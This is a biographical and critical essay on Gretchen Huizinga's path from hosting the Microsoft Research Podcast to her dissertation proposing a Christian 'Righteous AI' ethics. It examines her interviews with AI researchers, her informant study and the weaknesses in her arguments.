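# Gretchen Huizinga: from the Microsoft Research Podcast to AI and Faith

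## Education and work before the podcast

Gretchen Huizinga is an American podcaster and researcher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) from a Christian standpoint. She began hosting the Microsoft Research Podcast, a series of interviews with the company's scientists, in 2017. In 2022 she earned a doctorate at the University of Washington with a dissertation on what Christianity might bring to AI ethics. She is now a research fellow of AI and Faith, a multi-faith organisation that brings religious perspectives into the debate on AI ethics. According to its profile *Gretchen Huizinga, PhD*, she speaks on the subject in the United States and abroad.

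Huizinga says she is not an AI professional. She came to the field as an interviewer and spent three years getting Microsoft's researchers to explain their work to a general audience. She then began advocating a specifically Christian ethics for AI, in a debate she regarded as overwhelmingly secular.

AI ethics is the debate over how people ought to design and use AI. Between about 2016 and 2022, governments, companies and professional bodies conducted much of this debate by publishing lists of principles. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a review of 84 such documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. The reviewers found no principle common to all 84, but growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) describes more agreement in a different set of prominent documents,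 with fairness appearing in every one and privacy and accountability in 97 per cent. Such principles fed into the OECD's AI Principles, the EU AI Act and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation. But they rarely gave engineers much operational detail, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still reports a gap between principles and practice. Huizinga would later argue that principles alone could never close that gap.

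### Degrees and first jobs

Huizinga holds master's degrees in Mass Communication and in Learning Sciences and Human Development, as well as a PhD, according to the speaker's note for her Seattle Pacific University lecture *Righteous AI*. The note does not give a university or year for either master's degree. It also describes her as "an English major at heart", which does not necessarily mean that her first degree was in English. She does seem to count herself among English majors, though. In *Righteous AI* (2023), an interview for the Lanier Theological Library in Texas, she muddled a metaphor about weaving and remarked that English majors should not do that.

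Biographical notes like these are decent evidence of posts and degrees, which a university or an employer could easily contradict, but poor evidence of dates. They cannot establish why someone changed direction or whether her work influenced anyone. A second note adds little to the first, because Huizinga presumably supplied the wording each time. The author page at Evangelical Focus, a Christian news site, lists the same two master's degrees in nearly the same words. The Seattle Pacific note repeats a joke about Huizinga wearing better shoes than a podcast warrants, which had appeared years earlier at the end of her post launching the Microsoft series, *New Microsoft Research Podcast invites you to log on, tune in and geek out*.

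Huizinga told the Lanier Theological Library that she started out teaching English in middle and high schools, then moved into media production in Seattle in the 1990s, when the city's film business was busy and grunge was at its height. She summed up the rest of her working life as a series of occupations. She said she finds it hard to introduce herself, and compared the difficulty to that of estate agents pricing a house when nothing nearby is similar.

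The longest list of these occupations is in *#WhoWeAre*, an interview on AI and Faith's own site. Besides teaching and media production, it includes writing, qualitative research, and work as an adjunct professor, a software product planner and the director of a private family foundation. *Microsoft Research Podcast Producer and Host Gretchen Huizinga joins the AI and Faith Board*, which AI and Faith published when she joined, also lists public relations. Neither page gives employers or dates for these jobs, so their order is uncertain, except that the teaching and media work came first.

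Huizinga told the Lanier Theological Library that she regards her various jobs as callings from God, who wove them into the place she had reached by 2023. This is a statement of faith made in hindsight. In more ordinary terms, teaching and media production both consist largely of making a subject understandable to non-specialists, which the Microsoft podcast also required. In her launch post, Huizinga called herself as interested in computer science as a person "who can't do the math" could be. She added that she had spent most of the previous decade studying the effect of digital media and technology on culture, partly through her own qualitative research. Her academic interest in technology therefore goes back to around 2010, well before she was involved with Microsoft's laboratories.

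### A year in educational software

In her dissertation, *Righteous AI*, Huizinga (2022) set out her qualifications for writing about AI, beginning with a year as a qualitative researcher at an educational software company. She does not name the company or say when she worked there. She writes that the job taught her the basics of how a firm develops software, and "how large the gap between hope and hype can be" when the firm tries to deliver what customers expect on an unrealistic timetable.

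The company's main product was a learning management system, software that schools typically use to distribute and track coursework. Many similar systems were on the market. The company's larger ambition was personalised learning, in which an AI system would tailor instruction to each pupil. It was in early talks with inBloom, an educational data project of the Gates Foundation. According to Huizinga, inBloom collapsed once parents and others realised that "the AI version of a private tutor" was a serious threat to student privacy. She lost her job because the company closed. She does not write that inBloom's collapse caused the closure, and the two events may be unrelated.

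inBloom itself left a much fuller record. Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017), in *The Legacy of inBloom*, interviewed 18 people who had taken part in the project or dealt with it, among them school administrators, engineers, parents and former Gates Foundation staff. The foundation put $83.3 million into the project in 2011, when it was still the Shared Learning Collaborative, a consortium of nine American states. Together with money from the Carnegie Corporation the total came to about $100 million.

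Schools kept their records in paper files and incompatible programs, often on unconnected computers. The planned platform would store the records in a standard form, turn them into reports for teachers, and let learning apps from many suppliers use them. Its founders also wanted to reduce the big educational publishers' control of the market and make it easier for smaller vendors to enter. That may be why the platform interested a company whose learning management system was one of many.

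The public launch was in February 2013, and the closure was announced in April 2014. In between, parents and advocacy groups objected that the data might damage children's prospects later in life or end up with advertisers. The timing was also bad, because Edward Snowden disclosed the American government's surveillance of phone and internet records that summer, and a data breach at the retailer Target affected an estimated 70 million customers later in the year. The participating states dropped out one by one. State legislators later introduced more than 400 bills on student data privacy.

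These dates show roughly when Huizinga held her undated job. Her employer's talks must have taken place between 2011 and the spring of 2014, and at the end of that period if the project already had its later name.

Huizinga's one-sentence account of the failure simplifies it. inBloom was a data store with a set of connections, and other companies were supposed to build the private tutor on top of it. Its backers did have the tutor in mind, though. Bulger and colleagues recount that Bill Gates told CNN in November 2011 that one-on-one teaching was close to the ideal, because the teacher can see where a pupil is confused or bored and adjust. They also give more causes for the failure than Huizinga does. Privacy objections drove the states away, but the project had also failed to explain its benefits to the people whose support it needed, and cautious school districts were uncomfortable with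 its developers' habit of working fast and correcting later.

The project was also hyped. Vicki Phillips, a Gates Foundation director, introduced it in 2011 as a huge app store for teachers with the best features of Netflix and Facebook. Bulger and colleagues point out that her post did not contain the words "data" or "privacy". The lesson Huizinga reports from inside one company therefore fits what happened to the far larger project that company was negotiating with.

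It is hard to judge how much the year shaped Huizinga's thinking, because she described it some eight years or more later, in a passage meant to establish her credentials. But she pairs hope and hype again at the very start of her dissertation's introduction, where she suggests that perhaps no other technology carries as much of either as AI. The year also gave her an early look at a company offering a personal service in exchange for personal data, a practice that would soon become a common concern in AI ethics.

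### How the doctorate changed subject

When the podcast began in 2017, Huizinga was already well into a doctorate. Her launch post describes her as finishing a PhD on the impact of technology on culture. It doesn't mention religion or ethics, though she wrote that computer science interested her especially for its effect on "us as humans". She submitted her dissertation about five years later, on a different subject.

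Huizinga had resumed work on her dissertation by early 2020. When AI and Faith announced her election to its board, it reported that she had learned of the organisation from James Wellman while "re-engaging" work on the dissertation, that Wellman would be one of her advisers, and that the thesis would deal with the religious side of AI and ethics. The announcement is undated, but it mentions her 30 months of podcasting, and her profile on the same site gives March 2020 as the month she joined. The word "re-engaging" implies that she had put the doctorate aside, presumably while producing a weekly show, but she has not explained the interruption in her published accounts of the project.

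Wellman was a professor at the same university and chaired its Comparative Religion programme. The University of Washington's staff page, *James Wellman*, lists American religious culture, history and politics as Wellman's fields, along with a doctorate from the University of Chicago and an earlier degree in practical theology from Princeton Theological Seminary. Wellman had no background in computing but was a founding expert of AI and Faith. Through the introduction, Huizinga later found her first interviewees among the organisation's founding members.

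AI and Faith reports an introduction and an advisory role for Wellman, but not who first thought of joining religion to AI ethics. Huizinga gives much of the credit to the podcast, which she calls a weekly crash course in AI research. Through it she met researchers who were starting to criticise the technology's mistakes and dangers. Her Christian convictions predated both the podcast and Wellman's involvement by decades. She probably found the topic through the interviews, and Wellman then gave her a way to pursue it in a university and a circle of people who already took the combination seriously.

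AI and Faith's *Congrats to AI&F Research Fellow Dr. Gretchen Huizinga on "Righteous AI"* lists Stephen Kerr as chair of the examining committee, with Walter Parker of the College of Education, Wellman, and the computer scientist Edward Lazowska as the other members. The dissertation's title page lists only the reading committee of Kerr, Parker and Wellman. Huizinga defended the thesis on 2 June 2022.

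Friends, colleagues and prospective committee members also asked Huizinga why a study of Christianity and AI should come out of a college of education, and she admits in her preface that the arrangement had at first seemed odd to her too. She begins her answer with the field's vocabulary. Engineers speak of machine *learning*. They build neural networks, named after and partly inspired by the brain, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by receiving rewards, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a signal. If computer scientists borrow their models from the study of how people learn, people who study learning have some standing to comment on the result.

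She then argues that education has historically aimed to form character as well as intellect, and cites the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg among those who saw mental and moral growth as connected. In her view, American university departments of education now largely neglect moral education, while families and churches have kept it up. She takes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that a child's development combines a biological line with a social and cultural one. This leads her to doubt personalised instruction by AI, which her former employer had hoped to sell. She suggests it may be popular because people picture the brain as a computer and forget that children also develop through other people. If education is meant to form the whole person, and love matters as much as intelligence, then designers of such systems have to ask what they are optimising for.

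Huizinga's preface makes a persuasive case for including ethics in the study of education, but parts of the argument are weaker. She relies on the limits of machines as they stood in 2022, asserting that AI had yet to match people at applying what they learn from one task to another. A year later she was describing generative models that did things their makers had not expected and could not explain. She also uses Vygotsky loosely, since the passage she quotes concerns biology and culture, and the "connection between mind and soul" is her addition. Nothing in the argument singles out Christianity or explains why a college of education should study adult technology professionals, the people she interviewed. She says she came to think the college ideal only after the project had begun, so the preface reads best as a defence of a place where she already was. The podcast and the meeting with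 Wellman tell us more about how she came to choose her subject.

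## The interviews for Microsoft Research and the Beatrice Institute

Tricia Mayer, the director of digital engagement at Microsoft Research, asked Huizinga by telephone whether she would like to host a new podcast about the division, which had more than 1,200 researchers in seven laboratories across five countries. Huizinga wrote in her launch post that she was elated because these were the people she had always wanted to talk to. She became the show's executive producer as well as its host.

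The plan was to interview one researcher a week, in conversations that Huizinga called "purposeful, but not scripted". They dealt mainly with the research but also introduced the person behind it, including what got them up in the morning and what kept them up at night. Digital Trends' *A new weekly podcast offers an inside look at Microsoft Research* gave the company's reason for the show: Microsoft was so big that it struggled to keep the public informed about its projects. The podcast was therefore publicity, however curious its host was. Microsoft commissioned it, drew most of the guests from its own staff and published the results, so Huizinga had little reason to cross-examine guests about the company, though some did criticise AI.

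### Two periods as host

The show probably began at the end of November 2017. Episode 9 came out on 24 January 2018 and episode 14 exactly five weeks later, so counting back at one episode a week puts the first on 29 November. Microsoft Research's podcast feed dates episode 4 to December 2017, which fits that schedule.

The first period ended in the summer of 2020. Episode 119 came out on 8 July, and nothing followed until May 2021. When the show came back, Microsoft's researchers mostly interviewed each other. The feed doesn't name the host of episode 119, but if it was Huizinga, her first period lasted about two years and seven months. In her dissertation she rounds this up to three years and says she interviewed more than one hundred researchers, which is credible. At least four of the 119 numbered episodes were repeats, but others had several guests, such as one in September 2018 for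 which Microsoft Research lists three interns.

Huizinga returned on 3 May 2023, after finishing her doctorate, to host the first episode of *Collaborators*, a series about researchers and the people they team up with. Another episode, with the gaming executive Haiyan Zhang, probably came out on 20 July 2023, the date on Microsoft Research's *Podcasts* page. Microsoft's feed dates it to July 2022, ten months before the series started. By December 2023 Huizinga was also hosting *Abstracts*, short conversations about new papers, and in 2024 she hosted *Ideas*, about the beliefs and influences behind a researcher's work. Microsoft Research advertised *Ideas* as covering the "positive human impact" that the research aims for, so good news was part of the format. She was no longer the only host, as Amber Tingle presented some episodes of *Abstracts* and Johannes Gehrke had his own series.

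The latest episode that lists Huizinga as host is from 22 May 2025. In this episode of *Abstracts*, Huizinga and Lu (2025) discussed disappointing results from Alex Lu's paper on AI models for single-cell biology. The models did worse than simpler methods when researchers used them without further training. Microsoft Research's descriptions of later episodes, up to 20 October 2026, do not mention Huizinga, but some name no host, so it is uncertain whether this was her last episode.

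### Ece Kamar and Kate Crawford

Much of the first period had little to do with ethics. In the autumn of 2018, for example, Huizinga's guests talked about automated machine learning, three-dimensional sound and storing data in DNA. Two interviews from early 2018 did deal with the social effects of AI, and they are where one would most expect hard questions.

Microsoft Research's *Life at the Intersection of AI and Society with Dr. Ece Kamar* (2018) is an interview with a senior researcher who studies how people and AI systems can work together. Huizinga asked about "blind spots", the errors a system makes because its training data left out part of the world. Kamar's example was face recognition that fails on dark-skinned people. Huizinga added a simpler one that Kamar had used before, in which a system trained only on white cats and black dogs mistakes a black cat for a dog. Kamar wanted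 to pay workers on crowdsourcing sites to find and correct errors, and to let users report failures. Huizinga asked what this would look like in practice, and later where a developer would put a button for reporting failures. Like these, most of her follow-up questions were requests for clarification, and she seldom asked her guest to defend a position.

She then asked how developers could do the right thing early, so that nobody had to "make a law that says, 'You can't do that.'" Her wording implies that legislation is a sign of failure. Kamar agreed that the field should act before someone forced it to, and mentioned the Partnership on AI, through which Microsoft and other large companies were working on best practices. She also warned that regulators could make things worse if they didn't consult AI experts. For instance, a company that doesn't collect demographic data about its users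 can't find out whether its system treats some groups worse than others. The difficulty is real, but the argument also suits companies that want to keep collecting data. Huizinga didn't pursue the point, and wondered instead how to get the public engaged in the topic rather than just entertained by it.

Near the end, Huizinga asked whether people should worry about forming emotional connections to machines. Kamar described an experiment in which people treated the same algorithm very differently depending on whether the researchers called it a person or a computer agent. She added that an emotional connection might sometimes be good for people, and gave the example of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that many people in China talked to, some of them perhaps because they had no one else. Huizinga next asked how Kamar had ended up at Microsoft Research. A sceptical interviewer would instead have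 asked what Microsoft gained from these attachments, or what would happen to the users if it shut the service down.

Kate Crawford was a more critical guest. She was a principal researcher at Microsoft's New York laboratory and had co-founded a group there on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, as well as the AI Now Institute at New York University. In the transcript published by Microsoft Research (2018), Huizinga asked her what "the trouble with bias" was, quoting the title of a talk Crawford had given to about 8,000 people at a machine learning conference.

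Crawford answered by distinguishing two kinds of harm. A system does *allocative* harm when it denies someone a job, bail or credit. It does *representational* harm when it demeans a whole group, even if no one in the group suffers a specific loss. For example, an image search for "CEO" brought up white men in suits, and the first woman was often a Barbie doll. Crawford and her colleagues had reviewed the research and found that computer scientists mostly studied allocative harm.

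When Huizinga asked why more data would not solve the problem, Crawford said that a large sample can be as skewed as a small one. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs that developers used to train face recognition, was around 79 per cent male and 84 per cent white. Software for predicting whether an offender would commit another violent crime learned from past crime data, and American police had long been more likely to stop and arrest people of colour and people in poor areas. Adjusting the algorithm would not remove that history, so Crawford wanted engineers to work alongside people who knew the field, such as criminal justice or health care. Huizinga agreed and said she was hearing the same thing "over and over".

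Huizinga also asked about people who become data without knowing it. Crawford's example was a traffic app, which constantly experiments on its users and sends some of them by slower routes to keep the fast ones clear. This hardly matters on the way to work, but a parent driving a sick child to hospital has no way to opt out.

Huizinga was more open about regulation than she had been with Kamar. She said AI was in a "Wild West phase", brought up the European data protection law due to take effect that May, and asked whether companies could oversee themselves or governments should step in. Crawford said there were no easy answers and that it would be interesting to see how the European law worked out. Huizinga tried again, pointing out that the law applied to anyone doing business with Europe. Crawford moved on to China's social credit system, which she thought had counterparts in the United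 States. They had not settled who should oversee companies like Microsoft when Huizinga suggested that the question would make a good subject for research and changed the topic.

She got a more definite answer when she asked who should tackle the problems, and how. Crawford wanted companies to test AI systems before releasing them in fields such as health care, education and criminal justice, much as drug companies test medicines, and to publish the results. She also wanted them to keep checking the systems after release, because data go out of date. One study had suggested that medical data had a half-life of four months.

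Huizinga did not ask about a fault in a Microsoft product in either interview. Crawford was the one who brought up Bing, the company's search engine, alongside Google. Huizinga ended both interviews by sending listeners to Microsoft's website, in Kamar's case to learn what the company was doing to make AI "reliable, unbiased and trustworthy". The transcripts are good evidence of what Kamar and Crawford thought but weaker evidence of what Huizinga thought, since a host may ask a question on the audience's behalf or agree out of politeness. Her interest in personal agency does seem to be her own, because she introduced the word. She asked Crawford how people could recapture agency in a world of apps, and near the end she said that ordinary users could not be lazy and had to "take agency".

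### The crash course

Huizinga described the job as a weekly crash course in AI research that led her to the field's internal critics. The dates fit that description well, since she had interviewed both Kamar and Crawford within about three months of the launch. Crawford told her that interest in fairness had surged in the previous 18 months, so Huizinga began the show just as the subject was becoming prominent inside the big companies.

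The interviews don't account for the Christian part of her project. Neither guest discussed religion, and Huizinga alluded to it only figuratively, when she complained of a "separation of church and state" between technology and the humanities. But Crawford had argued that engineers needed help from other disciplines, which easily leads to the question of why theologians should be left out. Huizinga eventually asked that question, though something else may well have led her to it. By 2023, when she spoke to the Lanier Theological Library, she counted "this area of AI ethics and Christianity" among her callings.

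### The Beatrice Institute

Between her two periods at Microsoft, Huizinga conducted interviews for the Beatrice Institute, a Christian academic organisation with a fellows programme in Pittsburgh. In one of these interviews, which Mind Matters News rebroadcast in March 2022 as *What Does It Mean to Be Human*, she introduced herself as a principal investigator of the institute's project Being Human in an Age of Artificial Intelligence. The project's two main questions were what makes humans special and what it means to flourish in a technological future. Huizinga was therefore researching the subject herself when she conducted the interview, and she was about to defend a dissertation on a closely related one.

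Her guests included Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, and Shanen Boettcher, who had left a career in technology to study world religions. The Christian writer Tertullian had asked what Athens had to do with Jerusalem, and Schuurman asked the same of Silicon Valley. He answered that Christians should see their technical work as part of the biblical story of creation, fall and redemption, according to Genealogies of Modernity's *Will There Be Computers in Heaven?* Boettcher had run a study in which people put religious questions to an AI system. According to Genealogies of Modernity's *Can AI Reignite Our Faith?*, the participants felt they were speaking privately because a machine would not judge them, and they deferred strongly to its answers. Boettcher thought the lack of sources and links made the answers seem more authoritative.

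Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches both computer science and theology, addressed the question about emotional attachment that Huizinga had asked Kamar. Genealogies of Modernity's *Can AI Be Our Neighbor?* outlines an argument against AI companions. Computers are most useful for things people do badly, so it is odd that people want to build computers in their own image. Herzfeld thought people were looking for another mind to relate to, and were projecting human intelligence and motives onto machines much as they do onto dogs. She considered it "wishful thinking" to call AI a neighbour or give it human rights. She believed that emotion requires a body, so a computer cannot feel anything or meet a person's need for relationships.

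Many philosophers would reject the premise about bodies, because they think a mind depends on how a system is organised and could exist in other materials. But Herzfeld had a further argument that holds even if they are right. Living among other people is supposed to involve friction, which wears off a person's rough spots. A robot that was always cheerful and told its owner only what they wanted to hear would not do this, whether or not it had feelings. Herzfeld's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kamar's hope that XiaoIce might help lonely people, although a chatbot could plausibly comfort someone for an evening and still make them worse company over several years. The subject was the theme of the whole Herzfeld episode, whereas it had come up in only one question at Microsoft.

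The conversation with Robert J. Marks shows much more of Huizinga herself. Marks is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University and directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The centre belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this view, which holds that life shows evidence of a designer.

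Marks argued that computers would never be creative or sentient and would never understand anything. He relied on the Church–Turing thesis, which he explained as the claim that the simple machine Alan Turing described in the 1930s could do anything a modern computer can, given vastly more time. Greater speed therefore cannot overcome a limit that applies to Turing's machine. Huizinga supported the argument by asking whether this held for future computers too and adding that AI is a computer. But the thesis shows only that some problems are beyond every such machine, not that creativity or understanding is one of them. Marks needed a separate argument for that, and Huizinga did not ask for one. He also said that AI had so far failed to acquire common sense. His example was the sentence "I can't cut down that tree with this ax because it's too small", in which a computer would struggle to tell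 whether the tree or the ax was too small. Current language models handle such sentences easily.

Huizinga also asked Marks to separate the hope from the hype, which she said she asked of everyone who worked on AI. Marks blamed the hype on "seductive semantics", such as headlines about "self-aware" machines that never define the word, and "seductive optics", such as putting ordinary software inside a robot with a human face. They then discussed *claquing*, the 19th-century practice of paying people to applaud at the French opera. Huizinga had looked it up and found that the clappers also learned to charge for not booing. Marks thought that AI had its own claqueurs, and that publicists and producers did the same job today.

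She told Marks that she had started each interview on her previous podcast by asking what got the guest up in the morning, and had later asked what kept them up at night. The launch post mentions both questions, but neither is in the Kamar or Crawford transcript, so they must have become a habit later. When she asked Marks what kept him up at night, the question led to a discussion of his book in favour of autonomous weapons. He argued that superior technology wins wars and deters enemies, that hostile governments would ignore any treaty, and that such weapons already existed, including an Israeli missile that circles a battlefield until it detects radar and then destroys the source.

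Huizinga had introduced the topic by saying that many people thought AI should stay out of it. After hearing Marks's case, she replied that the objectors were "not factoring in that other people are" building the weapons. She said that human nature was fallen and would not change, and added, "So this whole defense system is necessary." She may have been summarizing Marks's argument for listeners, but she stated it as her own conclusion. Herzfeld, by contrast, had worried that the desire to win would override ethical limits on such weapons.

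Huizinga told Marks that the prevailing worldview in high tech was sceptical of Christianity, "if not openly hostile" to it. She also said that the whole world had believed in a created origin of life until Darwin, which overlooks the ancient philosophers who did not. She said nothing similar in the Kamar or Crawford interviews, where she asked how systems worked, what could go wrong and who should fix it. She asked Marks how a Christian idea of flourishing differed from a materialist one, and for a biblical view of a life without friction.

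On this last question she disagreed with Marks. He quoted Ecclesiastes on toil as a gift from God, but he remembered hoeing weeds out of the corn as a boy and was glad that machines now did it. He expected AI to make life more enjoyable and free enterprise to replace the lost jobs. Huizinga wondered whether this was "a computational version of the prosperity gospel", the teaching that God rewards believers with health and wealth. She brought up the film *WALL-E*, in which people live in such comfort that computers make all their decisions and they lose their agency. She had raised the same worry with Crawford four years earlier. She then changed the subject and asked Marks what legacy he hoped to leave.

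## The dissertation and the idea of Righteous AI

Huizinga's dissertation starts from the claim that humanistic ethical principles, which rest on human reasoning alone, are necessary but insufficient for good AI, even if governments turn them into law. She adds that people who build AI should acknowledge a divine intelligence above their own. She therefore argues that religious voices should help frame AI ethics. She says she wants to add a missing voice to the debate and does not want a "techno-theocracy".

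Her evidence that principles fall short is reasonable. In a survey by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, 68 per cent of 602 experts expected that most AI systems in 2030 would not follow principles focused on the public good. She also quotes Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed published guidelines and concluded that they seldom affect developers' decisions. But Hagendorff blamed weak enforcement and complained that companies' voluntary promises discourage binding law, which supports legislation at least as much as religion. Huizinga argues that law would fall short too, citing biotechnology, where nobody can stop scientists in a country that rejects the rules, but a Christian ethic would face the same difficulty in a country that rejects Christianity.

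### Why be good, and how

Huizinga's central argument is that ethics requires people to be good, while religion gives them the why and the how. The "why" is a reason to give up money or power when doing right requires it. The "how" is the strength to do so, which Christians believe comes from the Holy Spirit. Suppose an engineer knows that an app collects too much data but releases it anyway because competitors do the same. The engineer would learn nothing new from a statement of principles. On Huizinga's account, a believer would have a reason not to release the app and help in acting on it.

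Huizinga accepts that nobody is consistently good, even with God's help, and quotes Paul's admission that he wants to do right but lacks the ability. Her claim must then be that faith makes people better than they would otherwise be. Researchers could test this by comparing the decisions of religious and non-religious developers, but she cites no such comparison.

Huizinga also argues that a debate without religion leaves out most people's point of view, since Pew estimated that 84 per cent of the world's population belonged to a religion in 2010. That figure covers every faith, so it is an equally good reason to consult Muslims or Hindus. Huizinga accepts this and says she chose one religion to keep the project manageable. Her other supporting argument is that the values in AI ethics have religious roots, and that a secular framework is really a religious one that assumes atheism. But she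 notes in her literature review that the Rome Call for AI Ethics, released by the Catholic Church, largely mirrors the principles that companies publish. Since the Church can endorse nearly the same principles, they can't depend on atheism.

### Shannon Vallor's secular alternative

The philosopher Shannon Vallor agrees with Huizinga that rules are not enough. In her book *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor argues that people need to cultivate "technomoral virtues", character traits that would help them live well with unpredictable new technologies. But she wants to separate this virtue ethics from religion. Huizinga quotes her argument that religious systems are poor candidates for a global ethic because they "speak only to their believers".

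Vallor is still willing to learn from religious traditions. A review of her book *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how she draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist thought to build her own theory. She could presumably borrow from Christianity in the same way, as long as people outside the faith could accept what she took.

Huizinga replies that no ethics will suit the whole world unless it agrees with the ultimate reality of a good and righteous God. She adds that Christian ethics has an advantage over other ethics because it relies on God's grace as well as human effort. This will persuade people who already agree with her, but Vallor's problem was how people with different beliefs could share an ethic, and Huizinga assumes that one of those beliefs is true.

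Front Porch Republic's *Technology and the Virtues* (2018) gives a better reply to Vallor, who had written that she found it unappealing to pray for a salvation people could do nothing to earn. It argues that religious communities may be the only global ones able to form their members' character deeply, and that people who consider salvation unearned may be humbler for it. An atheist could check both claims, and they give a secular ethicist a practical reason to want churches involved.

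### Twenty-one interviews

Huizinga looked for people who knew both technology and Christianity. She began with founding members of AI and Faith, on whose board she sat, and asked them to suggest others. Almost everyone she approached agreed to take part. Her 21 informants, as she calls them, were five Catholics and 16 Protestants in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. They included data scientists, company founders, philosophers and theologians. She referred to each by the name of a Catholic saint, and only two of the names were women's.

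Over two months, she interviewed each informant on Zoom for about an hour, which produced roughly 250 single-spaced pages of transcript. She analysed each transcript while still conducting interviews and adjusted her questions as she learned more, a method called constant comparison.

Her biggest adjustment was to drop her original plan. She had built the questions around a 2019 paper by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues, who wanted researchers to study where ethical principles conflict. For example, a company can improve a service by collecting more personal data, but its users lose privacy. Similarly, a more accurate algorithm may treat people less equally.

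The informants were not very interested. Some changed the subject, and others said these conflicts were a matter of human nature and had little to do with AI. Benedict said privacy was not a true dilemma, because a company can encrypt its data. Encryption uses more computing and energy, so a start-up will choose the cheaper option. Huizinga came to think that many supposed dilemmas were excuses made by people who knew what was right and didn't want to do it. She turned to the broader questions of how worldview affects AI, whether Christianity has anything unique to contribute, and how it might make AI ethics more robust.

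Adjusting the questions is normal in this kind of research, but it deprived her of the best test of her thesis. If Christianity offers guidance that secular ethics lacks, that guidance should show in hard cases. Some of the conflicts are also real. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot both mean the same thing for each group and have equal error rates. Good intentions won't change that, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Jonas came close to the problem when he asked whether an accurate picture of the world shows it as it is or as it ought to be.

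### What the informants said

All the informants agreed that worldview shapes how people approach AI. Huizinga grouped her other findings under six themes: evil, sin and idolatry, which are the problems people face, and transcendence, provenance and love, which they look to for guidance.

Most informants believed in evil as a personal, spiritual force. James said secular technologists have no category for it and talk instead about a few "bad actors" among otherwise decent people. Sin, on the other hand, affects everyone. Joseph traced biased algorithms to the fallible people who write them, and Huizinga concludes that AI probably won't be fine even with the right people in charge. She wants companies to account for sin when they plan products. A secular engineer might do much the same by assuming any colleague could cut corners and giving nobody unchecked power.

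Idolatry means trusting technology for what only God can provide. Robert, a machine learning researcher, said his employer treats users' attention as love and would never encourage them to love something else more. James pointed out that AI systems, unlike the idols of the Old Testament, can hear, speak and move. Transcendence is a reality above human beings, and the informants thought people who deny it are prone to hubris. Huizinga's example is the hope of escaping death through technology. Michael said AI might improve health care and driving but would do little for people's inner turmoil.

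Huizinga takes the term *provenance* from data science, where researchers record the origin of a dataset so that others can judge its quality. She wants a similar record for ethics. Mark credited Christianity with the ideas that everyone has rights and that rulers should serve the ruled, and wondered whether such ideals could survive without Christians. Benedict thought Western atheists were relying on what little remained of Christian ethics.

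Huizinga considers love the central theme. The informant she calls Christian said that most laws forbid things, while the command to love one's neighbour can be obeyed in a million ways. Anthony contrasted justice, which keeps accounts, with blessing, which doesn't need to. His contrast works better for gifts than for bail decisions, because a defendant whom software has wrongly labelled dangerous wants the accounts to be accurate.

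Nicolas, a philosopher, disagreed with much of the project. He divided AI ethics into four parts: the handling of data, the accountability and bias of models, the predictions models make, and AI personhood, which includes how people should treat non-organic beings. He thought secular ethics could handle the first three fairly well. He thought religion mattered most for personhood, and that Christians had a better answer to why anyone should care about ethics. His interview was the shortest but is the most useful for judging the thesis, because he accepted Huizinga's point about the "why" while leaving most of the day-to-day work of AI ethics to secular methods.

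### How far the evidence goes

Huizinga writes that she did not intend to prove a point of view or to generalise to a larger population. The study is valuable as a record of how some well-informed Christians think about AI. But she also writes that her informants confirmed her thesis, which they could hardly do, since they all shared the faith under study. Her third question, which asked how Christian teaching might make AI ethics more robust, also presupposed that it would.

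The dissertation also had no comparison group, so its description of materialists comes mostly from Christians. A few interviews with secular engineers could have shown whether they really lack a concept of malice. Huizinga presumes that most technology workers are materialists, although the survey she cites found that only about half were atheist or agnostic.

Interviews can't show where ethics comes from, which is a question for historians. Even if Mark is right about the origin of rights, an idea can outlive the beliefs that produced it, as chemistry outlived alchemy. On whether ethics works without God, Huizinga cites the Soviet Union and other communist states, which demanded self-sacrifice without religion and mostly collapsed. But those states also had dictators and planned economies, and she doesn't discuss largely secular democracies such as Denmark.

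Her informants were divided on this too. Jerome said that without God there was no real reason to behave. Joan said that atheists also want to improve the world, because God made everyone in his image. Dominic came closest to offering evidence about conduct. Many engineering students headed for jobs in aerospace and defence had taken his course on the ethics of nuclear weapons because they wanted somewhere to think about their careers. He saw this as proof that religious traditions affect how people act, but the students had already chosen those careers, and he didn't say that any of them changed their plans.

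### Righteous AI

While analysing the interviews, Huizinga noticed that the Bible calls God things such as holy, merciful and righteous, but never merely ethical. She therefore proposed Righteous AI as a higher aim than Ethical AI, but immediately admitted, "I don't know what that is yet." Joan and Benedict had both used the phrase "Righteous AI" in their interviews, and Benedict thought that technology ultimately had to be holy.

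Huizinga sketches Righteous AI as powerful but restrained, putting the good of others first. Social media algorithms would direct people to love their enemies and stop feeding their outrage, and companies would value righteousness above return on investment. Righteous AI would also "solve the trolley problem by leaving ninety-nine sheep just to save one". In the trolley problem, someone must choose whether to let a runaway tram kill several people or divert it so that it kills one. The shepherd in the parable leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for a lost one but doesn't sacrifice them, so the story is little help in programming a driverless car.

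A deeper difficulty is that machines have no faith, so they can't be righteous in the Christian sense Huizinga follows. In this teaching, people cannot become righteous by obeying rules. God makes them righteous through the death of Jesus, and they respond with love. Huizinga sees the problem and suggests that the better question may be how to make righteous humans. But then "Righteous AI" describes the makers and their motives. Two companies could release identical software and only one version would be righteous, so a buyer or regulator couldn't use the term as a standard. After her defence, Huizinga told AI and Faith that her next research question was what righteousness would look like in machines.

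### Weapons and moral machines

Huizinga thinks Christian developers should first ask whether they should build a system at all. If the answer is no but an aggressor is building it, she thinks they may have to build it too, under strict limits. Martin had rejected this reasoning in his interview, saying that another person's willingness to do something didn't justify his doing it. Huizinga doesn't address his objection when she discusses the subject.

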